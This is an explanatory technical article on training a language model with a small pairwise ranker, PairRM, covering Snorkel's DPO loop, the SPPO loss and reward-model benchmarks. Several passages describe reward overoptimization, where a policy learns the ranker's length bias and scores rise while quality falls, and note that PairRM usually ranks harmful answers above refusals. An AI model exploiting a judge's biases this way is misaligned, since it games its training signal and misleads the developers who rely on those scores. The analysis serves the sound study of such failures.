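# Training a language model on the judgments of a small pairwise ranker

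## How a small ranker comes to train a larger model

The last stage in training a chatbot is usually preference learning. Developers collect several answers to the same prompt, have the answers compared, and adjust the model to write more like the preferred ones. In OpenAI's early work, paid contractors made the comparisons. A second model can also make them, and it can be far smaller than the model it helps to train.

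Snorkel AI, a company that sells tools for preparing training data, released the standard example in January 2024. It started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model with 7 billion parameters that could already follow instructions. One round went like this:

1. The model wrote five answers to each of 20,000 prompts.
2. PairRM, a ranker with 0.4 billion parameters, compared the five answers and put them in order.
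3. Snorkel kept the top answer and the bottom one, and trained the model to favour the top one.
4. The updated model wrote the answers for the next round.

Snorkel ran three rounds without having people, or any model larger than Mistral's, mark the answers. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used the same ranker, starting model and split of about 60,000 prompts into three portions, but changed the update rule and added a second starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The paper described PairRM as the "sole external supervision".

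This training loop is still in use. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), each policy, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, writes two stories per prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the policy trains on that choice. The judges are language models rather than compact rankers like PairRM.

### The parts of the loop

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning that here means this distribution over answers. The *reference model* is a frozen earlier copy of the policy that serves as the baseline for measuring every change during training.

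The judge can have one of two designs. A *pointwise reward model* reads the prompt and one answer and outputs a score. A *pairwise ranker*, such as PairRM, reads the prompt and two answers together and outputs the probability that the first is better.

In *LLM-Blender*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) argued for comparing answers side by side. They wanted to pick the best answer from eleven language models, and they argued that good models' outputs often differ so little that scoring each one in isolation can miss the difference. Even people find it hard to grade an answer on its own. The argument should apply more strongly to Snorkel's loop, where all five answers come from a single model.

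Comparing answers in pairs takes more work, though, since five answers need only five pointwise scores but make ten pairs. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, add that a pairwise ranker gives no global score, so fully ranking many candidates takes more computation.

### From scores to probabilities

A pointwise score means nothing by itself. The usual way to turn two scores into a prediction is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

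P(y beats y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(y) is the score of answer y. Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so A should win about 73% of the time. If answer C scores 0, A beats C with probability sigmoid(2), about 0.88. Adding 100 to all three scores would not change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the differences between scores.

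The formula also rules out circular preferences. If A is more likely than not to beat B, and B to beat C, then A must be more likely than not to beat C. PairRM can put A over B, B over C and C over A. It outputs a relative score for each pair, which Wu and colleagues pass through the same sigmoid, but the scores for different pairs don't have to be consistent. Wu and colleagues consider this an advantage because psychologists have found similar loops in human choices.

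Averaging gives an order for the five answers even if the pairwise judgments form a loop. The *win rate* of an answer is its average probability of beating the answers in the comparison set. Wu and colleagues include the answer itself in that set, as a tie with probability 0.5. An answer that beats its four rivals with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 therefore has a win rate of 0.70.

### Keeping the policy close to where it started

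A policy that chased the judge's score with no restraint could drift into text unlike anything the judge had seen in its own training. Developers therefore keep track of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Their measure is the *KL divergence*:

KL = the sum over all answers y of π(y) × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

In this formula, π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model gives to it. With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference model gives each 50%. If training moves the policy to 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. If the policy is identical to the reference model, the KL divergence is zero.

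The classic training objective is the judge's average score minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

Developers used to pursue this objective with reinforcement learning, repeatedly sampling an answer, scoring it and updating the policy. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a much simpler calculation on pairs of answers has the same optimum. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the reference model's. The update is strongest on pairs that the policy still has in the wrong order and shrinks as it gets them right.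 DPO has no explicit penalty because, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the reference model introduces the KL constraint implicitly.

DPO's selling point was that it needs no separate reward model, because Rafailov and colleagues assumed a fixed collection of human preferences. Snorkel had no such collection for its own model's answers, so it reintroduced a separate judge to produce the pairs. It kept DPO's stability and low cost. In Snorkel AI's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we're not there anymore)* (2024), the engineer Hoang Tran recalls that in earlier reinforcement-learning experiments the loss exploded and the model sometimes became very repetitive.

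### What "no human labels in the loop" means

People's choices reach the policy through the data used to train the ranker, before the loop begins. LLM-Blender, the project behind PairRM, lists six datasets. They include OpenAI's collection of judgments on pairs of summaries, WebGPT's set of about 20,000 comparisons of answers to questions, and Anthropic's set of roughly 170,000 chats in which an annotator marked the better of two replies. A fourth comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between anonymous models.

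The label "human" is doubtful for the remaining two, although LLM-Blender describes all six as human-preference datasets. One has the word "synthetic" in its name, and the other, UltraFeedback, was built with GPT-4, as Gao and colleagues note. Wu and colleagues' claim that their method works without extra supervision from GPT-4 or any other stronger model therefore holds only for the training rounds, because the ranker had already been trained on some of GPT-4's judgments.

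During policy training, the ranker's weights stay fixed while the policy's answers change from round to round. If the ranker ranks a confident wrong answer above a hesitant right one, the wrong answer becomes the training target, and no annotator corrects the mistake. Wu and colleagues also used PairRM's win rates on held-out prompts to choose their training settings, so the same ranker supplied the training signal and determined which version of the model counted as best. People still chose the ranker, the prompts and the number of rounds, but they didn't judge any of the answers.

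A developer who wants more influence over the training can build their preferences into the ranker beforehand. Tran gives the example of a bank whose chatbot must never offer anything like personal financial advice. The bank's experts could help build a ranker that reflects this rule, and that ranker could then judge the chatbot's responses. Tran doubts that Snorkel would use PairRM for such customers, because PairRM learned what a general audience likes.

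### The two alternatives

OpenAI's InstructGPT project is the usual point of comparison for training on fresh human labels. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. OpenAI trained a pointwise reward model on the rankings and then trained the policy against it. It could repeat the two steps by having contractors rank answers from the current best policy and training a new reward model on those rankings.

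OpenAI's policy training was more like Snorkel's loop than it first appears. It also ran on prompts without human labels, using a reward model in their place, and most of the comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. OpenAI used a reward model of 6 billion parameters for policies of up to 175 billion, partly to save compute and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. The largest policy was therefore about 29 times the size of its judge, while Mistral was roughly 16 times the size of PairRM. Training a large policy with a small judge was already established practice, but the PairRM runs did not go back to people for new labels between rounds, and their judge was tiny in absolute terms.

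Human labels are also imperfect. OpenAI's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. But when the policy develops a new bad behaviour, a person can notice it and rate it lower, and the next reward model will learn from that rating.

The other alternative is to prompt a large model to act as judge. This takes no training, and a developer can change the criteria by rewriting the prompt, whereas changing a ranker's criteria means retraining it. A large judge can also catch errors that a small one misses, but it costs much more per verdict.

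### Why use a small ranker

Snorkel's staff first cite the cost of human ratings. Tran writes that OpenAI hired many people to rate responses and that most companies cannot afford to. In its announcement of the model, Snorkel AI (2024) likewise presents its approach as a way around "a slow and expensive manual labeling process".

Recent work has measured how much time and money a small scorer saves compared with a large model as judge, though none of it concerns PairRM or ordinary chat. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) compares a small trained scorer with Claude Sonnet 5 at finding errors in the steps of AI agents. Claude Sonnet 5 cost $10.70 to $27.20 per 1,000 items and took 7 to 10 seconds per item. The scorer cost $0.06 to $0.73 per 1,000 items and took about 0.3 seconds per item.

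One of Snorkel's rounds involves 200,000 distinct pairs (ten for each of 20,000 prompts). At the prices above, judging them would cost between $2,140 and $5,440 with the large judge and between $12 and $146 with the small one. These estimates are rough, because those prices are for a different kind of item than chat answers. A company could pay the larger bill for a single round, but the cost becomes a problem when a developer wants dozens of runs or uses reinforcement learning, which can require millions of verdicts. *OSReward* (2026), a study of judges for models that operate computers, concludes that frontier models are too expensive to use at that volume.

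The clearest measurement of how much accuracy a developer loses by using small judges comes from *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trained a model to check factual claims. Its default judge had 32 billion parameters. Replacing it with eight judges of 400 million parameters each, about the size of PairRM, cut a training run from 240 GPU-hours to 48, though training the small judges took a one-time 24 GPU-hours. Accuracy fell from 86.3 to 85.8 on the main tests and by about one point on each of two outside benchmarks. But those judges had learned one narrow task, and there is less reason to expect such a small loss from a general ranker that has to judge poems, code and medical questions.

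*OSReward* reports less encouraging results. On its hard subset, Claude Opus 4.8 judged 69.7% of cases correctly, and running it on the full test set cost about $100. The best judge costing under $3 got 57.0% right. Over the full set, where most cases are easier, cutting the price 42-fold lowered accuracy by only about three points. A developer who tests a cheap judge on typical cases could therefore easily miss how much worse it does on hard ones.

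PairRM takes little compute because it is small, despite being pairwise. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training with a pairwise language-model judge took roughly six times as long as training with a pointwise one on the same hardware.

The remaining motive is independence from proprietary models. Many developers train on answers or judgments from GPT-4 or a similar model, so their results depend on it. Snorkel wanted to avoid relying on the outputs of larger models, and PairRM runs on a developer's own machines. This independence is only partial because of UltraFeedback's origins.

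### Three questions about a judge this small

PairRM scores answers but cannot write them. Using it to train a larger model assumes that telling which of two answers is better takes less ability than writing the better one. The judge's size alone is a poor guide to whether this assumption holds. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge of 1.7 billion parameters trained a higher-scoring policy on science questions than a judge of 8 billion did, with everything else in the run held equal. That result compares two judges with each other and doesn't show how much better a policy can become than its own judge.

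The ranker's random mistakes add noise, much of which averages out over thousands of pairs. Consistent mistakes are worse because each round selects the answers the ranker scores highest, including those it overrates, and the next round starts from a policy that writes more of them. Past some point, the ranker's scores can keep rising while real quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

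Some of the preferences that the policy learns from the ranker have little to do with quality. Snorkel found that PairRM favoured longer answers and that its own model learned to write them. The AlpacaEval leaderboard, which used another language model as the judge, had the same bias, so writing longer answers raised the model's rank. When the leaderboard began to adjust for length, at Snorkel's request, the model's score dropped from 34.9 to 30.0. A ranker trained on other people's judgments of what is helpful or harmless may also pass on values that are much harder to spot than a preference for length.

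## Choosing and testing the ranker

PairRM is a fine-tuned version of Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder, which is a language model that reads text but does not write it. It processes the whole input at once, so each word in one answer can affect how the model represents each word in the other. LLM-Blender attributes PairRM's accuracy to this joint processing and to its training data. The weights in LLM-Blender's *PairRM* repository total 1.74 GB, which is small enough for a laptop.

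### How PairRM compares two answers

Jiang and colleagues describe the mechanism for PairRanker, the earlier version of PairRM:

1. The software joins the prompt, answer A and answer B into one text, with a special marker before each part.
2. The encoder reads this text and produces a list of numbers for each marker. The numbers represent the part that follows the marker.
3. A small network combines the prompt's numbers with answer A's and outputs a score for A. It then does the same for B.
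4. Subtracting B's score from A's gives a margin. A positive margin puts A ahead, and a larger one means more confidence.

During training, the loss raises the score of the better answer in each pair and lowers the score of the worse one. PairRanker learned which answer was better from automatic measures of similarity to a reference answer. PairRM learned it from six preference datasets:

| Dataset | What it compares | Source of the labels |
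|---|---|---|
| summarize_from_feedback (OpenAI) | Summaries | People |
| webgpt_comparisons (OpenAI) | Answers to questions | People |
| hh-rlhf (Anthropic) | Chat replies | People |
| chatbot_arena_conversations (LMSYS) | Replies from two anonymous chatbots | People |
| synthetic-instruct-gptj-pairwise (Dahoas) | Answers to instructions | Models, judging by the name |
| UltraFeedback (OpenBMB) | Answers to instructions | GPT-4 |

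Text beyond a ranker's input limit cannot affect its verdict. LLM-Blender's model card lists limits of 1,224 tokens for the prompt and 412 for each of the two answers, or 2,048 in total. A token is a word or a piece of one, so 412 tokens is roughly 300 words of English. PairRanker allowed only 128 tokens for each part.

### Order effects

The encoder uses each word's position in the input, so swapping the two answers changes what it computes. A ranker can therefore favour whichever answer comes first. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the answers' order during training to make the verdicts more consistent.

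Their worked example, with five answers to one prompt, shows how much inconsistency can remain. Answer 3 beats answer 2 by a margin of 1.69 in one order and 0.12 in the other. The sigmoid function converts these margins to probabilities of 84% and 53%. All ten pairs have the same winner in both orders, but a margin of 0.12 is close to reversing the result.

The remedy is to score both orders and average them. Let m(A, B) be A's margin over B when A comes first, and m(B, A) be B's margin over A when B comes first. Then:

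averaged margin for A = (m(A, B) − m(B, A)) / 2

Suppose A is better by d, and coming first adds a constant bonus b. The margin is then d + b when A comes first and −d + b when B does, and the formula returns exactly d. If the bonus depends on the answers, for example because a long answer gains more from coming first, half the difference between the two bonuses remains in the result. For answers 3 and 2, the averaged margin is about 0.9, which corresponds to a probability of 71%.

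Scoring both orders doubles the number of ranker runs from 10 to 20 for five answers, so a round the size of Snorkel's needs 400,000 runs. Jiang and colleagues offer a method that compares the best answer so far with the next one, which takes only four comparisons for five answers. But it finds only the best answer, and Snorkel's loop also needs the worst.

The way a developer combines the margins also affects which answer ranks first. By default, PairRanker adds up each answer's margins over all its rivals, in both orders. In the worked example, this puts answer 5 just ahead of answer 4 because answer 5 beats the three weak answers by more, even though answer 4 beats answer 5 in both orders. Averaging probabilities, as the win rate does, puts answer 4 first.

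### How often PairRM agrees with people

LLM-Blender tested PairRM on the pairwise test set of Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter judge model. PairRM agreed with the reference choices 59.05% of the time, compared with 61.9% for GPT-4, 59.85% for the 13-billion-parameter reward model UltraRM, and 54.8% for Auto-J itself. PairRM did best on language-processing tasks (62.5%) and creative writing (61.6%), and worst on exam questions (52.8%). It trailed GPT-4 by the most on code, where it scored 58.3% to GPT-4's 69.2%.

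These figures look low partly because random guessing would probably score well under 50% on this set. Several models score around 30%, which suggests that a tie counts as a third possible verdict. On another set of human judgments, from the chatbot test MT-Bench, LLM-Blender reports 34% for random guessing, 59% for PairRM and 64% for GPT-4.

On this evidence, LLM-Blender describes PairRM as approaching the 2023 version of GPT-4. PairRM looks much worse on RewardBench, a harder test that Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (2024). RewardBench has about 3,000 prompts, each with two answers. People have verified that one answer is better, often because the other has a definite flaw such as a bug or a wrong fact. Random guessing scores 50%. The table compares PairRM with ArmoRM, a model with 8 billion parameters that led the ranking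 at the time.

| Category | What the judge has to do | PairRM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Tell a good answer from a clearly weaker one | 90.2 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | See through trick answers and small differences | 52.2 | 76.8 |
| Safety | Favour refusals of dangerous requests and answers to harmless ones | 40.1 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | Favour correct maths and code | 49.0 | 97.3 |
| Prior Sets | Match the choices in older preference datasets | 69.6 | 74.3 |
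| Overall | Weighted average, with Prior Sets at half weight | 59.2 | 89.0 |

PairRM comes close to the leader in two categories, Chat and Prior Sets. Its Prior Sets score overstates its ability, because PairRM had trained on other parts of some of the same datasets. Lambert and colleagues report that disagreement among annotators limits accuracy on this kind of data to 60–70%. PairRM had learned what annotators tend to choose, but it did no better than chance when the better answer depended on a fact, a calculation or a refusal.

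### What the safety and reasoning scores mean for a sole judge

The safety average hides a simple pattern. PairRM chose the refusal in only 9% of pairs about dangerous requests and 1% of pairs about offensive ones. On harmless requests that contain alarming words, it chose the helpful answer 95.2% of the time. On two other sets of requests that a model should refuse, it chose the refusal about 36% of the time. So it usually ranked an answer above a refusal, even when the refusal was right. (The published average of 40.1 seems to rest on swapped prompt counts for two of the subsets. With the counts that Lambert and colleagues list, it comes to about 47.7, still below chance.)

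Lambert and colleagues measured 49.2% accuracy for PairRM on Anthropic's own harmlessness comparisons. A developer who read only the model card would not expect this, because LLM-Blender reports 84.5% on the harmlessness part of a different test.

Suppose a policy answers a dangerous request five times and refuses three times. PairRM would probably rank a harmful answer first and a refusal last, and DPO would then make refusals less likely. This can happen only if the training prompts include such requests and the policy's responses to them vary. If all eight responses are refusals, no pair contains both a refusal and a harmful answer.

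PairRM's reasoning average of 49.0% combines very different scores on code and maths. On code, where the two versions often differ by only a token or two, it scored between 60% and 68%, depending on the programming language. On maths it scored 33.3%, so it chose the wrong solution two times out of three. Training on those judgments is worse than training on random guesses, because it pushes the policy towards wrong answers.

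The maths figure may exaggerate the problem. People wrote the correct solutions and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a judge that favours the way language models write would fail even if it could follow some of the maths. GPT-3.5 scored only 40.6% on the same pairs. In Snorkel's loop, all five answers come from one model, so this difference would mostly disappear. A developer can avoid the problem by not using the ranker for maths and code, where known answers and automatic tests can show which solution is right.

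PairRM's size does not fully explain the safety result. Lambert and colleagues also tested Better-PairRM, a variant from another developer. It scored 83.2% on safety and still ranked the helpful answer first on 87.6% of the harmless requests. Its maths score of 29.5% was slightly lower than PairRM's, and its Chat Hard score fell to 39.3%. A ranker of this kind can learn when to favour a refusal, but the variant got no better at identifying wrong answers.

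### Testing substance against style

In many of RewardBench's chat pairs, a strong model wrote the better answer and a weak model the worse one, so a judge can score well by recognising the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that removes this shortcut.

GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, both correct and incorrect, but the harmful ones came from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1. For chat, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into good answers, and human annotators checked the results. For maths and code, they sampled repeatedly until they had one correct and one incorrect solution.

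They then produced each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Three styles of correct answer against three styles of wrong answer make nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three levels:

- Easy: the correct answer has the richer style.
- Normal: both answers have the same style.
- Hard: the wrong answer has the richer style.

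In one example, the correct answer says that the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment illustrates superposition, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored it 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong, but the score only dropped to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to this wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

The leading judges of 2024 did badly on the hard level. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.6%, worse than guessing. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives its other scores as 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal pairs and 92.5% on RewardBench. The RewardBench score alone would have made it look like an excellent judge. A much larger model, with 340 billion parameters, did not solve the problem either, averaging 69.5% over the three levels.

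Liu and colleagues tested no model with fewer than 2 billion parameters, so they have no result for PairRM. PairRM's input limit would also be an obstacle, since by their count the correct chat answers with Markdown average 423 tokens and the maths solutions average 720. A developer who wanted to run this test on PairRM would have to write shorter versions.

### Does reading two answers together make a judge more superficial?

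Showing a judge both answers could make its judgments better or worse. It can detect a single word that makes one answer wrong, but it can also detect that one answer is longer or tidier, and may favor it for that reason. A judge that sees only one answer can't make that comparison.

Jiang and colleagues found that rankers were more accurate overall when they read two answers side by side. PairRanker's rankings had a correlation of 0.47 with ChatGPT's, against 0.41 for the best ranker that scored answers one at a time. ChatGPT could have favored some answers for their style, so the higher correlation doesn't show that PairRanker judged substance better.

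RewardBench includes a more useful comparison, between PairRM and a pointwise reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. Both use the DeBERTa-v3-large encoder. The OpenAssistant model scored 22.8% on Chat Hard, and PairRM scored 52.2%. On the four groups of trick questions, where the wrong answer often reads well but responds to a slightly different instruction, the OpenAssistant model scored between 0% and 8%, and PairRM between 31% and 57%. These results fit the idea that processing both answers together helps a small encoder avoid favoring fluent wrong answers, but the two models did not have the same training data.

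The advantage of pairwise judges nearly disappears in larger models. Of two judges built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the pairwise one scored 65.8% on Chat Hard and the pointwise one 65.1%. Reading both answers at once doesn't guarantee a high score either, since the two SteamSHP models do this and scored only 36.8% and 33.1%.

Jian and colleagues' results suggest that how a judge reaches its score can matter a great deal. They trained two judges from Qwen3-8B on the same data, both of which read one answer at a time. One outputs only a score, while the other writes criteria for the prompt and then marks the answer against them. On RM-Bench's hard level, the score-only judge reached 56.2% and the judge with written criteria reached 74.7%. Untrained Qwen3-8B scored 62.8%, so learning to output only a score from preference data had made the model easier to mislead with style, even though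 its RewardBench score rose from 78.1% to 86.3%.

None of these comparisons trains the same encoder on the same dataset in both formats, as a clean test would. For now, a developer has more reason to consider a ranker's hard-level accuracy than whether it is pairwise or pointwise. Jian and colleagues raise a separate objection to pairwise judges that write out their verdicts. They argue that reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, and that converting comparisons into scores introduces errors and makes training less stable. A DPO loop avoids most of this problem because it trains on pairs.

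### Compact judges since PairRM

A developer choosing a small judge now has better options than PairRM. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a family of pointwise reward models that starts at 0.6 billion parameters, about one and a half times PairRM's size. They accept up to 16,000 tokens, which makes long answers much less of a problem, and they have no order effects because they score each answer separately. They were trained on 26 million examples that people and AI models curated together.

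The table gives average scores on two benchmarks. One covers knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. The other measures how well the judge picks the most helpful or the most harmless of several answers.

| Model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 family | Knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 67.5 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 65.0 | 70.6 |
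| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 72.9 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 69.5 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 73.3 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 80.0 | 82.5 |

On helpfulness and harmlessness, the smallest model beat an earlier Skywork model 45 times its size, which scored 61.5. It scored 68.4 on helpfulness and 69.1 on harmlessness, with no sign of PairRM's lopsided results on safety. In maths it matched the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge at 82.1, but it was much weaker on coding, at 59.5 against 73.8. PairRM was tested on different benchmarks, so these scores do not show exactly how large the improvement is.

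Another approach adds a small judge to a model that the developer is already running. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) took the internal activations of models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and picked out features that occur more often with good answers than with bad ones. A small network then turned those features into a score. The method needed only about 1,000 labelled examples, and its accuracy on truthfulness and safety matched or beat that of most of the reward models in the comparison. Training it adjusts less than 1% as many parameters as training an ordinary reward model does, but the large model still has to process every answer, so the method takes more compute to run than PairRM.

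*RewardBench 2* (2025) is a better guide than the original RewardBench for a first selection among current judges. Its subsets include factuality, maths, focus and ties. Scores on it have a correlation of 0.87 with the results of best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the judge keeps the one it ranks highest. Scores on the factuality subset correlate most closely with those results. However, best-of-n sampling does not change the model, so the correlation does not show that a high-scoring judge will train a good policy.

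### A short test on the policy's own answers

Public benchmarks contain other models' answers, which are often easier to tell apart than several answers from one policy. A few days' work before training can show how well the ranker judges the policy's own answers:

1. Sample five answers to each of several hundred training prompts, with the same settings as the planned run. Count how many prompts and answers exceed the ranker's input limit.
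2. Score every pair in both orders and record how often the winner changes. Leave those pairs out of training, or treat them as ties.
3. Take the top and bottom answers for each prompt, since these are the pairs that training will use. Ask people to choose the better one without seeing the ranker's verdict. For maths and code, use known answers or automatic tests instead.
4. Calculate accuracy separately for each type of prompt. With 200 pairs of one type, a measured accuracy of 60% is uncertain by about 7 points in either direction, which is just enough to tell it from chance.
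5. Add some dangerous requests and some harmless ones that sound alarming. For each, pair a refusal with an answer and check which one the ranker puts first.
6. Rewrite some correct and incorrect answers in plain and rich styles, as in RM-Bench, keeping them within the input limit. Measure accuracy on the pairs in which the wrong answer has the richer style.
7. Where accuracy is close to 50% or below it, take those prompts out of the training set or give them to a different judge.

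The policy's answers change as it trains, so the developer should repeat steps 1 to 4 with fresh answers after each round.

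## Turning comparisons into a training signal

PairRM outputs a probability for each pair of answers. Training on these probabilities requires a rule for which answers should become more likely and by how much. Snorkel used DPO. Wu and colleagues replaced it with their own loss, self-play preference optimization (SPPO), and kept the rest of the round nearly unchanged.

### One round, worked through

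Each round follows Snorkel's loop. The policy generates K answers to each prompt (K = 5 in both projects), and the ranker compares all K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of K. Training uses only the best and worst answers, and the updated policy generates the answers for the next round.

In SPPO, the updated policy becomes the reference model for the next round. The loss therefore limits only how much the policy changes in each round, and does not keep the third policy close to the original Mistral.

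Suppose there are K = 3 answers, A, B and C, and the ranker ranks A above B with probability 0.8, A above C with probability 0.9, and B above C with probability 0.6. Each answer compared with itself gets 0.5.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.733 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.433 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.333 |

The three win rates average exactly 0.5, because every win for one answer is a loss for another. Training keeps A and C and drops B, although B's comparisons helped set the other two win rates.

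No set of Bradley-Terry scores could produce this table. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) points out that two of the probabilities determine the third under that model. If the odds are 4 to 1 for A over B and 1.5 to 1 for B over C, the odds for A over C must be their product, 6 to 1, which is a probability of 0.857, whereas a pairwise ranker can output 0.9.

### The DPO loss and the missing anchor

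For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the DPO loss is:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l))])

Each logarithm measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since the start of the round. The constant β comes from the KL penalty in the classic objective, and a larger β means a stronger penalty. Only the difference between the two logarithms enters the loss, so two very different outcomes can score the same:

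| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Outcome 1 | 20% | 2% | 78% |
| Outcome 2 | 5% | 0.5% | 94.5% |

In both outcomes, the preferred answer is ten times as likely as the rejected one, a gap of 2.3 nats. The DPO loss is identical, but in outcome 2 the policy produces the preferred answer half as often as before. The lost probability has gone to answers that the ranker never compared.

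This happens in real training runs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers fell after DPO, including on held-out prompts. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), which calls the effect likelihood displacement, produced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. When the two answers were similar in meaning, the tokens that gained the most probability were often opposite in meaning to the preferred answer. The paper also notes that displacement is not always a problem, since the probability may move to other good answers.

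Snorkel's loop is exposed to this because both answers in a pair come from the same model and may share much of their wording, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer can also lower that of the preferred one. Sampling new answers each round gives some protection. If probability has shifted to bad answers, they will appear in the next sample, where the ranker can rank them low. A fixed dataset doesn't allow this correction because, as *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, DPO has no preference signal for an answer that isn't in the data.

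### Deriving the SPPO loss

SPPO starts from an old rule for learning to play games, the multiplicative weight update. Applied to a policy, it multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its win rate against the current policy:

π_new(y) = π_old(y) × exp(η × win rate of y) / Z

The constant η (eta) sets the size of the step, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Taking logarithms gives:

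log(π_new(y) / π_old(y)) = η × win rate of y − log Z

Computing Z would mean summing over every answer the model could write. DPO avoids this by subtracting one answer's equation from the other's, which cancels log Z and leaves only the gap. Wu and colleagues keep the equation for each answer separate and replace log Z with the constant η/2. They then train the policy to make the two sides match, by minimizing the squared difference:

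loss = (log(π_new(y) / π_old(y)) − η × (win rate of y − 1/2))²

An answer with a win rate above one half gets a positive target and should become more likely. An answer with a win rate below one half should become less likely, and the probability of an answer with a win rate of exactly one half should not change.

With η = 2 and a preferred answer that wins with probability 1, the targets for the pair in the previous table are +1 nat for the preferred answer and −1 nat for the other. The SPPO loss, summed over both answers, is 2 before training. Outcome 1 lowers it to 0.47 and outcome 2 raises it to 6.85, so SPPO penalizes outcome 2 even though its DPO loss is the same as that of outcome 1, the good one.

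How well η/2 approximates log Z depends heavily on η. The table compares the exact update with SPPO's targets, in nats, for a policy that can write only A, B and C, each with probability one third.

| Answer | Exact change, η = 1 | SPPO target, η = 1 | Exact change, η = 1,000 | SPPO target, η = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.22 | +0.23 | +1.1 | +233 |
| B | −0.08 | −0.07 | −299 | −67 |
| C | −0.18 | −0.17 | −399 | −167 |

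At η = 1, the exact update and SPPO's target nearly agree, and A's probability rises from 33% to 41%. At η = 1,000, the value in Wu and colleagues' experiments, the exact update gives A practically all the probability. A's log-probability can rise by at most 1.1 nats, but SPPO's target is an increase of 233 nats.

Wu and colleagues show that log Z approaches η/2 when the judge is equally likely to prefer either answer in a comparison, and comes close to η when the judge has a strict ranking and η is large. They chose η/2 partly because inconsistent human preferences motivated their work. They also argue that the constant need not be exact, because it acts as a baseline, and subtracting the same amount from every answer's reward does not change the average direction of the update. That argument holds for training on all the sampled answers, but their experiments used only the best and the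 worst.

### When preferences go in a circle

Now suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. Every answer has one win, one loss and a tie with itself, so its win rate is (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.5. All three SPPO targets are zero, and the policy does not change. A DPO loop that breaks the tie arbitrarily could keep A and B, label A the winner and train on the pair as if the choice were clear.

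Preferences like these are intransitive, and no single answer is best. A policy that always writes A loses 70% of the time to one that always writes C. A policy that writes each answer a third of the time wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent. Game theorists call such a policy a *von Neumann winner* because no other policy beats it more than half the time. It is also the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each write an answer and the judge picks the better one, so neither side could gain by changing its policy alone. In the earlier example, where A beats both other answers, the von Neumann winner always writes A.

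SPPO aims at this policy, the von Neumann winner. Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from T rounds approaches it. The distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The theorem assumes that training carries out each update exactly and that η also shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

The published runs meet none of these conditions. They had three rounds, five sampled answers, the fixed constant in place of log Z, and η = 1,000. Putting that η into the inequality in the proof gives a floor of at most 0.05% on the average policy's win rate against any rival, which is no guarantee at all. (Wu and colleagues do not give this calculation.)

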